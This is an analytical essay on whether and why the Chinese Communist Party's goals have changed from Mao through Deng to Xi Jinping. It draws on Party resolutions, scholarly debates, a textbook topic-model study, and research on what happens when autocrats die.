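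The Cultural Revolution began in May 1966. The Central Committee later summarised the movement's theory as requiring one class to overthrow another "time and again". Many early Red Guards were the children of officials, and they treated political virtue as hereditary. In Daxing, a county on the edge of Beijing, local militants killed 325 people from families labelled "bad class" within a few days at the end of August 1966. The victims ranged in age from 38 days to 80 years.

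Yu Luoke, an apprentice worker in Beijing whose parents had been labelled Rightists, argued in a widely read essay published in January 1967 that family background should not determine a person's rights. The authorities executed him in 1970, when he was 27. The sociologist Andrew Walder estimates that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died in the political violence of the Cultural Revolution, most of them killed by soldiers, militias and officials restoring order.

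Senior Party members also became victims of the class struggle. The most prominent was Liu, who had declared the struggle won and then said it was unfinished. The Party expelled him as a "renegade, hidden traitor and scab", and he died in custody in 1969.

By this time the Party's substantive goals had changed, or at least Mao's had. Liu's congress had put the economy ahead of preventing a return of capitalism, and Mao reversed that order. He did not want the economy to collapse, and the resolution lists hydrogen bombs, satellites and steadily growing grain harvests among the decade's achievements. But he was prepared to paralyse ministries, close universities and remove most of the people who knew how to run the country to keep capitalism from returning.

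### The turn of December 1978

Mao died in September 1976, and a month later his colleagues arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, and three other radical leaders. The arrests removed the people most committed to the Cultural Revolution but did not change the doctrine. The new chairman, Hua Guofeng, promoted a rule that the Party would uphold whatever policy decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given, which critics called the "two whatevers". According to the resolution of 1981, a congress in August 1977 reaffirmed the theories of the Cultural Revolution.

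The Party changed its doctrine at the Third Plenum, the third full meeting of the Central Committee chosen by that congress, held from 18 to 22 December 1978. The plenum rejected the two whatevers, discarded the slogan "Take class struggle as the key link" and moved the focus of the Party's work to "socialist modernization". It did not authorise family farming, but villages were soon contracting land out to households, and by the mid-1980s the communes no longer existed. The special economic zones opened in 1980.

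In January 1979 the Central Committee ordered officials to remove the labels of landlords and rich peasants who had obeyed the law, and to classify their children as ordinary members of the commune. Over the next two years the Party reviewed the cases of the Rightists and cleared nearly all of them. It also declared that former capitalists were now working people, and that pedlars and small shopkeepers had never been capitalists. For these families, these decisions were probably the most important event in the Party's history since land reform. A young man from a landlord family could now apply to university, join the army or find a wife on much the same terms as his neighbours.

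The official reasoning was less generous than the decision. The former landlords and businessmen had become working people "through remoulding", in the resolution's words, so the Party could stop punishing them without admitting that it had been wrong to punish a child for what a grandfather had owned. This repeated Liu's 1956 argument that the exploiting classes had ceased to exist, so the struggle against them could no longer be the main task. Taken literally, the documents of 1978 and 1979 declare that the Party has reached a goal, not that it has given one up.

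The political scientist Alice Miller, in an essay in Chiu and colleagues' collection, treats Deng's reforms as resting on the same premises as the Eighth Congress, including the priority of economic development. Her view explains why the leaders could present such a large change as a restoration. Many of them had sat in the 1956 congress, and Deng had delivered one of its reports, so they only had to say that their earlier position had been right.

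### The resolution of 1981

The leaders still had to explain how a party that claimed to understand the laws of history had spent twenty years on a mistake. According to an editorial note to Deng's *Remarks On Successive Drafts* (1981), Deng and Hu Yaobang, who would soon replace Hua as chairman, began supervising the drafting of a resolution on the question in March 1980, with the Party theorist Hu Qiaomu in charge of the writers. The Central Committee adopted the resolution at a plenum of 27 to 29 June 1981. The *Communique of the Sixth Plenary Session of the Eleventh Central Committee* (1981), issued by the Central Committee, lists Hua among the seven men who presided, although the resolution said that it had been impossible to correct the Party's errors under his leadership.

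The resolution ranks Mao's achievements above his errors but holds him chiefly responsible for the Cultural Revolution. It reconciles these judgments by separating Mao from Mao Zedong Thought, which it defines as the Party's collective wisdom, tested in practice. It calls the theories behind the Cultural Revolution "obviously inconsistent" with Mao Zedong Thought. Mao's successors could therefore correct his understanding of Mao Zedong Thought.

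Dirlik quotes Deng's 1980 explanation for this caution, that exaggerating Mao's mistakes would discredit "our Party and state". Dirlik objects that separating the Mao who led the revolution from the Mao who launched the Cultural Revolution works only by denying the history that connects them. In launching the Cultural Revolution, Mao drew on the methods he had used and the reputation he had earned as a revolutionary leader.

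The resolution is also selective about other leaders. It calls the 1957 campaign against Rightists "entirely correct and necessary" and criticises only its excessive scope. Deng had directed that campaign and was later a victim of the Cultural Revolution, so he had reasons to condemn the Cultural Revolution more severely. The resolution is therefore better evidence of what the leaders of 1981 wanted than of who was responsible for what in 1957.

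The Party's 1981 resolution on its history is unusually direct about what the leaders wanted. It restates the principal contradiction in terms close to those of 1956 and says that the Party's basic mistake was failing to persevere with the shift to modernisation. It says the Party should never again deviate from economic construction unless there is a large-scale foreign invasion, and that even then it should build as much as the war allows. The leaders were trying to bind their successors to this goal because they remembered how easily Mao had released the Party from it in 1957.

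The Party did not abandon class struggle entirely. The resolution says class struggle will continue "within certain limits" for a long time and may grow acute under certain conditions. Opponents of socialism remained legitimate targets, and the Party would decide who counted as an opponent.

### From plan to market

In 1981 economic growth still had to come from a socialist economy. The resolution made state and collective ownership the basic forms and allowed working people to run individual businesses only as a complement, "within certain prescribed limits". That year's rules limited such a business to seven employees. In 1978 state firms had produced more than three-quarters of industrial output and collectives almost all the rest, and only about 150,000 of China's 95 million urban workers were self-employed.

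Some businesses soon outgrew the limit. Nian Guangjiu, who sold roasted melon seeds in Anhui province, employed more than a hundred people by the early 1980s. On any orthodox reading of Marx, he was a capitalist living on the labour of others. When officials asked what to do about him, Deng proposed to wait and see. In October 1984 he told a Party commission that closing the business would gain nothing and make people worry that the policy had changed.

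This small decision is better evidence than the 1978 documents that the Party's goals had changed. In 1978 the Party could say it had stopped fighting exploiters because none were left. Nian was a new exploiter, and the Party left him alone because his business was useful and closing it would frighten others. If the leadership had still wanted a society without employers, and had only believed it already had one, it would have treated him as a reason to resume class struggle. In April 1988 an amendment to the state constitution gave private firms legal status.

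The Party had to revise its doctrine to fit its economic reforms. In 1987 the Thirteenth Congress declared that China was in the "primary stage of socialism", a period of at least a hundred years in which the country had to develop its productive forces by whatever means worked. Communism remained the goal, but no one then alive was expected to achieve it. After the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests of 1989, conservatives in the leadership again asked whether each reform was socialist or capitalist. Deng replied during a tour of the south in early 1992 that planning and markets were both economic tools and that neither defined a social system.

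The Fourteenth Congress adopted his view that October and made a "socialist market economy" the aim of reform. The resolution of 1981 had assigned the market a "supplementary, regulatory role" beside the plan, but now the market would allocate most goods under state guidance. This changed the Party's policy and doctrine greatly but its ends less, since growth and national strength already came first. Some leaders of 1981 would still have disliked the change. The veteran economic planner Chen Yun valued the plan for more than its results, and had compared the market to a bird that needed the plan as its cage.

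The change was harshest for workers, the class in whose name the Party ruled. State firms dismissed well over 20 million of them in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and many lost housing and medical care along with their jobs. Private firms, which had produced almost nothing in 1978, came to account for most of China's output and new urban jobs. Hillman and Ji report that output per head rose from just over $600 in 1949 to more than $12,000 in 2024, and that the urban share of the population rose from 12 percent to nearly 65 percent.

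The Three Represents also changed the Party's official constituency. The disappearance of class from official language had liberated people with bad class labels, but it also meant that a dismissed steelworker in 2000 could no longer describe his situation in the Party's own terms. Dirlik observes that talk of class division has largely stopped in China, although inequality is far more severe than in the 1960s.

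Hu Jintao, who led the Party from 2002 to 2012, tried to deal with some of the damage. In October 2003 a Central Committee plenum called for development that would "put people first" (*yi ren wei ben*) and balance city and countryside, rich and poor regions, and economy and environment. Hu's government abolished the agricultural tax in 2006, extended subsidised medical insurance to the villages and stopped charging fees for compulsory schooling there. The 2007 Party congress wrote his "Scientific Outlook on Development", including the phrase "put people first", into the Party constitution.

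Hu's slogan "people first" introduced a new value in one respect. Under Deng, officials could measure success by their county's output, and Hu told them to count who benefited as well. The people were to be the main beneficiaries of development, but they gained no new power to decide what it was for. In practice, local officials still earned promotion largely through economic growth, which averaged about 10 percent a year in Hu's decade. Hu changed doctrine and social policy, but he adjusted the Party's goals rather than replacing them.

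The principal contradiction adopted in 1981 stood until October 2017, when Xi replaced it but kept its form and did not bring back class conflict. Xie, Cai and Yang point out in *The Philosophical Thoughts on the Theoretical Basis of China's Principal Contradiction* that the new version still contrasts what people need with what the economy supplies, but with a longer list of needs. Xi's list included fairness, security, a better environment and even democracy. The new version also refers to unbalanced development, which the China Daily article illustrated by noting that the average income in the mountainous province of Guizhou was less than a third of Shanghai's.

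### Lowenthal's theory of development and utopia

The German political scientist Richard Lowenthal described the general pattern in a 1970 essay, *Development vs. Utopia in Communist Policy*, before most of this had happened. He argued that Communist parties in poor countries come to power wanting both to modernise the economy and to create a classless society, and that these aims eventually conflict. Modernisation needs engineers, managers and skilled workers, who will do their best work only for higher pay and some security. Rewarding them creates a new privileged group, which the party must break up if it wants a classless society. So the party repeatedly launches revolutions from above against the results of its own economic progress.

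Lowenthal expected Communist leaders to put development first in the long run. He argued that as an economy grows more complex, each new upheaval does more damage, and leaders become less willing to accept the damage. Eventually they stop trying to remake society and just manage it, while keeping their monopoly on power. He wrote this during the Cultural Revolution, when Mao was still putting upheaval ahead of development, and within ten years China had changed as he expected.

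The events of 1957 fit the theory much less well. A full Party congress had chosen development, with the support of nearly the whole leadership, and Mao reversed that choice in about a year. Lowenthal could answer that China in 1957 was still a simple peasant economy, in which upheaval seemed unlikely to do much damage, and that he never claimed the move toward development would be steady. But the famine showed how much damage upheaval could do, and Mao still returned to class struggle in 1962. Harm to the country evidently does not change a party's goals unless it also changes its leaders' minds or leads to their replacement. And if every return to utopian goals counts as a temporary detour, almost no sequence of events could prove the theory wrong.

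The record since 1978 fits Lowenthal's theory better. No later leader has restored class struggle as the Party's main task, although several have had occasion to. But if Lowenthal is right, that would be a problem for the objection from history, because his theory explains only a party's move away from revolutionary politics, which happens once. It gives no reason to expect that a party which has given up utopia for growth will later put, say, individual liberty ahead of growth. The reversal of 1957 is better evidence that the Party can change its goals repeatedly, but that change was for the worse and led to tens of millions of deaths.

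Some of the conditions for another such reversal remain. Dirlik argues that because the Party needs Mao to justify its rule, it keeps his radical ideas available to anyone who wants to use them. Bo Xilai, the Party secretary of Chongqing, tried something similar from about 2008, combining revolutionary songs with egalitarian programmes and tighter Party control of the economy. In March 2012 the premier, Wen Jiabao, warned that the Cultural Revolution could happen again if the Party did not deal with inequality and corruption. The leadership dismissed Bo the next day. The Party constitution still says that class struggle may intensify under certain conditions.

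## Whether Xi Jinping Thought continues or reverses the reform era

Xi Jinping became general secretary in November 2012, eight months after Bo's dismissal. Party leaders had preferred him to Bo partly because he seemed less ambitious and had no obvious following of his own, as the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith recounts in *The 19th Party Congress*. Xi then gathered more power than any leader since Mao, and has revived enough of Mao's vocabulary that some observers think he is undoing the reforms Deng began.

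If Xi Jinping Thought reverses the reform era, the Party has changed its values a second time since Mao's death. That would make its values look more changeable, though few people who argue from history that the Party's values can change would welcome the direction of this change. If Xi Jinping Thought continues the reform era, the Party has wanted roughly the same things for nearly fifty years, and its record since 1976 shows one major change rather than a pattern of change.

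### What the doctrine ranks first

The doctrine's full name is Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era. Its most concise official statement is a list of ten points in the Central Committee's *Resolution on the Major Achievements and Historical Experience* (2021), the Party's third formal assessment of its own history, after those of 1945 and 1981.

The first point is that the Party's leadership is the defining feature of Chinese socialism and that members must uphold Xi's "core position" in the Party. The second sets the goal of making China a great modern socialist country by mid-century, and so achieving "national rejuvenation", the recovery of the standing China lost to foreign powers after 1840. The third restates the principal contradiction of 2017 and calls for progress towards "common prosperity". The next points cover reform, law, the economy, the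 armed forces and diplomacy, and the tenth and last requires the Party to govern itself strictly.

Common prosperity means narrowing the gap between rich and poor. Deng also used the phrase, though it sounds Maoist, and in 1992 he called prosperity for all the ultimate aim of socialism. Xi pressed harder for it from late 2020. Regulators stopped the share sale of Jack Ma's finance company, Ant, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 the government barred firms that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, and the technology company Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan to common prosperity. But in a speech on common prosperity that August, Xi warned against a "welfarism" that supports lazy people. Within months the government had postponed a wider trial of property tax, which would have been expensive for people who owned several flats.

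Security comes under the economy in the ten points rather than having a point of its own, and the Central Committee asks officials to balance it with development. In practice it reaches much further. Jude Blanchette, writing in Chiu and colleagues' collection, finds that Xi's security doctrine ranks domestic threats as the most pressing and allows the Party to treat almost any part of government as a security matter.

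Xi's attitude to tradition is a more obvious break with Mao. In 1966 Red Guards wrecked temples and burned books as remnants of "old culture". Mao and Deng both claimed to adapt Marxism to China's circumstances, but Xi claims to combine it with China's "fine traditional culture" as well, which gives the Party a second source of authority that is not based on class.

### From the handover of 2012 to the plenum of 2026

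Xi did not begin by criticising Deng. In January 2013 he told the new Central Committee that nobody should use the decades after 1978 to reject the decades before, or the reverse. The speech is weaker evidence of his views than closed-door remarks usually are, because the Party journal Qiushi published a long version only in 2019, and Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019) notes that outsiders do not know what changed in the text in between. In November 2013 the Central Committee promised the market a "decisive role" in allocating resources, a stronger phrase than Jiang or Hu had used.

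The Party congress of October 2017 wrote Xi's name and "Thought" into the Party constitution. Deng's name was added only after his death, and the constitution includes Jiang's and Hu's theories without naming either man. Fewsmith observes that Xi also set his "new age" apart from Deng's "new period", and that the new Politburo called him *lingxiu* ("leader"), a title previously used only for Mao and Deng. The congress named no successor. The Diplomat reported at the time that the congress also added to the constitution a Mao-era phrase saying that the Party leads everything.

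In the 2021 resolution, the Central Committee placed Deng, Jiang and Hu in one historical period and gave Xi a period to himself. It praised the 1978 decision to abandon class struggle as the Party's main task and stated that the Party has "never wavered" from that line. It called the Cultural Revolution catastrophic and repeated that Mao had completely misjudged class relations in China. In effect, it endorsed the goals of Xi's predecessors but complained that the Party had governed itself too laxly before 2012, which let officials ignore central decisions, buy and sell support, and become startlingly corrupt.

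The Party congress of October 2022 gave Xi a third term and added a call for "fighting spirit" to the Party's constitution. Three years later, Xi headed the group that drafted the Party's proposals for the economy up to 2030 and played a "decisive role" in it, according to Xinhua's *Key things to know about formulation of recommendations* (2025). Those proposals, the Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), keep economic development as the Party's "central task" and maintain the market's decisive role. They aim for output per person to match that of a "mid-level developed country" by 2035. But their first core principle is the Party's overall leadership, and their last pairs development with security. The government's plan, translated in EUCLERA's *The Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, follows the Party's proposals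 and has a chapter on strengthening the central leadership.

The plenum of October 2026 dealt with the Party itself. The *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) announced a new component of the doctrine, "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building", which concerns what kind of "long-term governing Marxist party" China should have. It also claimed that the Party had found two ways to escape the cycle in which Chinese dynasties rose and fell. One is the people's oversight of the government, which Mao proposed in 1945, and the other is the Party's "self-reform", which Xi added.

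The accompanying *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2026) credits Xi's leadership with removing "serious dangers" hidden in the Party, the state and the military. Only 162 full members of the Central Committee attended, although the 2022 congress had elected 205.

The communique also describes Xi's thought on Party building as the Party's "collective wisdom". Party leaders used the same idea in 1981 to correct Mao in the name of Mao Zedong Thought, and Xi's successors could do the same to him.

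### Miller's case for continuity

In her essay in Chiu and colleagues' collection, Alice Miller compares the Party's public language under Xi with its language since 1949. She identifies three themes as distinctive of Mao:

- Class struggle is the Party's first priority.
- Collective will can produce an economic leap even when the material conditions are missing.
- Mass movements are the way to deal with problems, including corruption among Party members.

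Miller finds none of these in Xi's pronouncements. Xi calls economic development the Party's foremost task, says it must respect economic realities, and relies on a disciplined Party that polices itself. Miller traces all of this to Deng and, before him, to the Eighth Congress of 1956.

She also points out that Xi inherited his targets. Jiang proposed in 1997 that China should be "moderately prosperous" by the Party's centenary in 2021, Hu kept the goal, and Xi made completing it a priority. On her account, each leader since Deng has set new goals within Deng's framework and dealt with the side effects of earlier success.

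Xi's tighter control seems to count against her argument, but she explains it with Lowenthal's expectation that a party which has given up revolution will become anxious about its hold on power and push its way back into society. Economic growth created rich and well-organised groups outside the Party's reach, and Xi came to power fearing a collapse like the Soviet Union's. He could therefore have tightened control to protect Deng's project.

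Miller cites Xi's praise for 1978, but this proves little, since a leader who meant to abandon Deng's goals might not admit it. Xi's silence on class struggle is stronger evidence. Mao had to announce that the country was full of class enemies to set students on their teachers and workers on their managers, and a leader who wanted a similar campaign would have to do the same. Andrew Wilson, in his preface to the same collection, considers it a fundamental change that the Party is now synonymous with one man, which Miller's comparison of themes could miss.

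### Rudd, Garnaut and Sorace

Kevin Rudd disagrees with Miller about what drives policy. In a Foreign Affairs essay written shortly before the 2022 congress, he argues that Xi has tightened Leninist discipline in politics, moved the economy back towards Marxist orthodoxy and made foreign policy more nationalist. He calls this Marxist nationalism and thinks that under Xi, ideology shapes policy more often than the reverse.

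Rudd's best evidence is economic. The market reforms promised in 2013 had stalled by 2015, and state-owned enterprises then received trillions of dollars from government investment funds. Party committees gained more influence over private firms' managers and major decisions. In a speech published in 2021, Xi described the present as a new starting point on the way to a higher stage of socialism. Rudd reads this as a challenge to Deng, who had expected China to live with inequality for a very long time.

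However, Rudd's explanation for the shift weakens his case that it was ideological. He says Xi lost confidence in markets after the global financial crisis of 2008 and the Chinese stock market crash of 2015, when shares lost nearly half their value. If a leader wants a rich and powerful country and decides that markets are less reliable than he had thought, he has changed his beliefs about the means to that goal. Deng, who judged markets by their results, might have drawn the same conclusion from the same crashes.

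The trend has also become less steady since Rudd wrote. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, and a law protecting private business took effect that May. This fits a long pattern Meg Rithmire describes in Chiu and colleagues' collection, in which the Party accommodates capitalists and then punishes them. Rudd sees in Xi a mixture of ideological purity and technocratic pragmatism, rather than a simple return to Mao.

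John Garnaut, a former journalist who advised the Australian government on China, made the more sweeping claim that Xi stands in a direct line from Lenin, Stalin and Mao. He made it in August 2017 at an Australian government seminar that the newsletter Sinocism circulated in January 2019. In his view, all of them wanted to engineer the human soul and used words as "bullets" rather than to persuade. He saw no end to Mao's or Xi's "quest for unity and regime preservation".

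Christian Sorace, who teaches Chinese politics, answered Garnaut in the Made in China Journal. In *From the Outside Looking In*, he objects that Garnaut's account leaves out history. Sorace argues that when Mao told the masses to "bombard the headquarters" and nearly brought down China's political system, he was not pursuing unity or preserving the regime. For Sorace, whether Xi is taking China back to the Mao era depends on whether mass politics and class struggle have any role in Xi's China. He concludes that they have none, and mentions a group of Maoist students who took Marx and Mao at their word and were then detained. He regrets that China gave up its revolutionary potential and failed to offer an alternative to capitalism.

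Sorace is right that Xi and Mao have different goals. Mao risked the Party's rule to stop capitalism from returning, while Xi's police arrest students for complaining that it has returned. But Sorace agrees with Garnaut that Xi is vigorously pursuing ideological control, which is what Garnaut most wanted his audience to notice. Garnaut's evidence supports a claim about how the Party intends to keep power. He is wrong to infer from it that Xi wants what Mao wanted, because a government can use control over speech to promote equality or to benefit shareholders.

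Other scholars fall between these positions. Steve Tsang, who co-wrote a book on Xi's doctrine, told The Wire China that the doctrine is unlike that of any leader since Mao, including Deng. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao* (2023) presents Xi's rise as part of a contest between conservatives and reformers that began in the 1980s and never ended. If so, Xi had no single reform programme to continue or reverse, because the Party's leaders had never agreed on one.

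### New layers on old doctrine

In *Layering Ideologies from Deng Xiaoping to Xi Jinping* (*China: An International Journal*, 2023), Shan, Gu and Chen measured the doctrine instead of interpreting it. They argue that each leader adds a layer of theory to the existing ones, trimming the older layers to fit but never removing them. A leader needs his own theory to show that he is in charge, but he cannot discard his predecessors' theories without offending their followers and damaging the Party's claim to rule. The Party drew that lesson from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's attack on Stalin in 1956, which it blamed for undermining the Soviet regime.

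To test this, Shan and colleagues analysed official syllabuses from 1983 to 1998 and standard textbooks from 2010 and 2018 for the compulsory ideology courses at Chinese universities. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a text each group accounts for. They chose keywords for some topics in advance, such as "China Dream" and "New Era" for Xi Jinping Thought. The model sorted the material into 60 topics, some of which they combined.

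| Topic | Share of the course materials |
|---|---|
| Marxist philosophy, political economy and theory of history | About 8 to 16 percent each, throughout |
| China's humiliation by foreign powers | 9 to 10 percent in 2010 and 2018 |
| Deng's theory | 12 percent in 1998, about 6 percent in 2018 |
| National rejuvenation | About 6 percent in 2018 |
| Mao's thought | 10 percent in 1998, between 3 and 6 percent in 2018 |
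| Xi's thought | 4 percent in 2018, its first appearance |
| Jiang's and Hu's theories | Between 1 and 4 percent each |

Each post-Mao leader's theory peaked while he or his chosen line was in charge, then shrank without disappearing. Marxism declined overall but remained the largest component, and Shan and colleagues conclude that Marxism, Deng's theory and Mao's thought still dominate.

Several trends associated with Xi began before him. Material on globalisation peaked in the syllabuses of 1988 and 1991, and material on private business was already falling steeply in the 2010 textbooks, under Hu. Material on "struggle" peaked around the Tiananmen protests, reached its lowest point in 1998 and rose again under Xi. The targets of struggle were separatists, corrupt officials, religion and hostile foreign forces, not capitalists. Shan and colleagues compare all this to Deng's "two hands" policy,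 in which one hand was reform and openness and the other was the Four Cardinal Principles. They think later leaders have emphasised one or the other but kept both.

The numbers partly reflect which courses were taught and which keywords were chosen. One of the courses is on the principles of Marxism, so the material was bound to contain a great deal of Marxism. The 1998 syllabuses included separate courses on Mao and Deng but no separate history course, which may partly explain why those two theories peaked that year and why national humiliation rose so sharply afterwards. The keywords for Mao's thought were the name itself, the "new democratic revolution" and the "socialist transformation" of the 1950s. They did not include class struggle, the idea Mao cared about most, because the Party had already cut it from the Mao it teaches, even though his thought kept its name and much of its space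 in the textbooks.

Layering therefore describes the Party's doctrine well but is weak evidence of the Party's goals, because the doctrine would look much the same whether Xi shared Deng's goals or had quietly dropped them.

The textbooks stop at 2018, and Shan and colleagues expected Xi's share to grow. Official documents since then fit the pattern. Under the Central Committee's 2025 proposals, the Party must "stay committed to" Marxism-Leninism and the theories of Mao, Deng, Jiang and Hu, but it must "fully implement" Xi's. The 2026 plenum then added another layer within Xi's own, but the Party has removed none of the older names.

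### What moved under Xi

Xi still calls economic construction the central task, as the leaders of 1981 demanded of their successors, but he has accepted slower growth for the sake of control. He let the campaign against technology firms run for over a year, although it cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars.

Xi's readiness to put the Party's rule ahead of growth is a real change of priorities, though it is not clear that Deng's underlying priorities were different. In 1989 Deng sent troops to clear Tiananmen Square, knowing that foreign governments and investors would react badly. He too put the Party's rule first when he thought he had to choose. Xi sees that choice even in ordinary times, in matters such as a tutoring company or a share sale, whereas Deng saw it only in an emergency. Much of the difference could come from what each man had witnessed, since Xi took office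 after the Soviet Union had collapsed and corruption had spread through the Party.

The Party's ends have changed only a little since 2012, judged by what counts as success and whose interests count. National strength and security now matter more, and household income somewhat less. Equality gets more attention in speeches than in the tax system. Business owners remain in the Party, and Xi has not called for treating them as an enemy class. The biggest changes are in the balance between control and growth and in the concentration of power in one person, which Deng had tried to prevent after seeing what Mao did with it.

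This only weakly supports the idea that the Party will keep changing its values. An observer in 2002 who had seen the Party move from class struggle to growth, and then to welcoming capitalists, might have expected independent courts or contested elections inside the Party next. Since then, the Party's economic policy has turned towards the market in 2013, towards the state after 2015, against the technology firms in 2020 and back towards entrepreneurs by 2025. Its leaders can evidently still revise their methods, but none of these turns changed how the Party measures success.

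Xi could still make a larger change, and it might not be welcome. In the Wilson Center's *Xi Jinping and Ideology*, Joseph Torigian suggests that the longer Xi leads and the more the propaganda apparatus builds him up, the more tempting "leftist" adventures may become.

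## What caused the Party's values to change

Xi has changed the Party's methods more than its goals. Since 1949, the Party has made only one large change to its goals that nearly everyone recognises. It came within about two years of Mao's death, when the Party stopped putting the defeat of capitalism first and began to judge itself by economic growth. Whether a similar change could happen again depends on what caused this one.

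The five main possible causes are the death of a leader, a disaster that people became free to discuss, comparison with other countries, the Party's need for people it could not simply order around, and local experiments that Beijing later copied.

### A leader's death

Mao died on 9 September 1976. On 6 October his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, called a meeting of senior leaders, and guards seized the radicals among them as they arrived. Other guards arrested Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, at her home. Wang Dongxing, who ran the leaders' bodyguard, supplied the guards. The prisoners became known as the Gang of Four.

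The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, argued that succession was the main weak point of regimes like Mao's. In a preview of the chapter, published on Econlib in 2005, he had asked whether such regimes were short-lived by nature or only by luck. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, his answer is that some lost wars and the rest softened when a new leader took over and saw how much better freer countries were doing.

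Evidence from other communist states is mixed on whether a leader's death changes a party's values. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's political prisoners within a few years of Stalin's death. In Vietnam, Le Duan died in July 1986 and a Party congress adopted market reforms that December. But North Korea has passed power from father to son twice without softening much, and Enver Hoxha's successor in Albania changed little until communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe. In China, Deng's death in February 1997 hardly affected the Party's goals. A death seems to matter most when the leader was blocking something that the surviving leaders wanted.

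In 1976 most of the surviving leaders wanted a different course. Torigian (2022), in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, used provincial archives, memoirs and the work of Chinese historians to conclude that "no real policy differences" separated Hua and Deng. This contradicts the familiar story that Hua clung to Maoism until Deng defeated him with a better programme. Hua did more than anyone else in the central leadership to support the special economic zones, and he backed some farm reforms sooner than Deng did. He told the Politburo in January 1977 that Deng's return to work was only a matter of time.

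Torigian even finds that the "two whatevers", the rule that made Hua look like a dogmatist, began as a clumsy attempt to prepare for Deng's return. An official named Li Xin was drafting a speech that had to bring Deng back without suggesting that Mao had been wrong to remove him, so he praised Mao as strongly as possible. The leaders then postponed the speech but published the praise in a newspaper editorial, and readers who didn't know about the plan took it as a sign that Deng would stay out.

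Deng had standing that Hua lacked. On 1 August 1977, at a celebration of the army's founding, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage, and the whole crowd rose to applaud. Deng had been back at work for less than a month, and Hua was still chairman. The leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers mocked it. They remembered Deng from the civil war, whereas Hua had risen during the Cultural Revolution, which most veterans hated. In an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*, Torigian says that Deng, while working to remove Hua, met dozens of people when Hua was abroad. Two sources told Torigian that in June 1980 Marshal Ye Jianying, who had helped plan the arrests of 1976, asked Hua whether they should arrest Deng too, and that Hua refused.

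If this is right, Deng's victory explains who ruled China in the 1980s much better than it explains why the Party's goals changed. It also weakens a claim Caplan later made in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on his blog Bet On It. He called China "amazingly lucky" to get Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic, arguing that revolutions select for true believers and that things seldom improve until the founding generation is dead. But Deng belonged to the founding generation, and the man he pushed aside wasn't a fanatic either. If China was lucky, it was in October 1976, when one side in the power struggle arrested the other first.

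According to a review of *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* published by Cambridge, only a handful of people at the top could take part in these contests. Once the Gang of Four were in prison, nearly everyone left in that group had reason to want the Cultural Revolution over. Torigian does not call the outcome inevitable, because the same people disagreed about how far and how fast to change course. Hua and Deng agreed in 1978, but that is little evidence of whether Hua would have left the melon-seed seller alone in 1984 or toured the south in 1992 to argue for markets, as Deng did.

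Mao is only one case, but two statistical studies have looked at leaders' deaths in general. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studies economic growth before and after 57 national leaders died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is close to random, whereas coups and elections often follow from the state of the economy. For each death, the study compares average growth in the five years before and after. If leaders made no difference, the changes in growth should have varied about as much as they ordinarily do in the same countries. Their variance was 31 percent greater than that, and 62 percent greater when the dead leader was an autocrat. The paper estimates that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raises annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

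Growth changed in no predictable direction after the 57 deaths, and the average change was almost exactly zero. So an autocrat's death makes a country's course less certain but does not reliably improve it, which is not quite what one would expect from Caplan's thesis.

China is one of Jones and Olken's most striking examples of leaders affecting growth, which averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. But it fits poorly with their finding that leaders had strong effects in autocracies without political parties and none in those with them, since China had one of the largest parties in the world. Perhaps Mao mattered so much because he had spent ten years breaking up the committees that might have restrained him, but such an explanation is easy to find after the fact. *Leader Value Added*, a World Bank study, raises a broader objection, that showing leaders matter in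 general does little to establish what any one of them contributed. Growth is also at best a rough sign of what a government values.

*When Dictators Die*, by Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, is about whether the regime survives. They examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office from 1946 to 2012, and reported the results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016). The regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. When leaders left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent. Regimes with strong institutions, such as a ruling party, collapsed after only 6 percent of deaths, compared with 22 percent for highly personal dictatorships. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think regimes tend to survive a dictator's death because the people around him have usually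 done well out of him and want to keep what they have.

These figures define a regime as the group in power and its rules for governing, so China after Mao's death in 1976 counts as a case of survival. The Party had expelled Liu Shaoqi as a traitor, and it was still in power when it cleared his name in 1980. A regime can therefore survive its ruler's death while its leaders change their minds about its purpose, and the figures would not show that change.

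### Disaster and the freedom to admit it

The famine killed far more people than the Cultural Revolution, yet it did not lastingly change the Party's goals. The leaders had a chance to stop it at Lushan in July 1959. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, sent Mao a private letter that praised the Great Leap Forward before criticising its exaggerated harvest figures and its fanaticism. Mao had the letter printed and handed round. A week later he told the meeting that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another army, and nobody wanted to test this threat. Daniel Koss, in Chiu and colleagues' collection, thinks the leaders could arguably have prevented tens of millions of deaths by stopping at that point.

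Several people at Lushan knew roughly what Peng knew but could not say so and keep their posts. Officials throughout the country learned from the campaign that followed to report good news, so silencing Peng also suppressed much of the information that might have proved him right.

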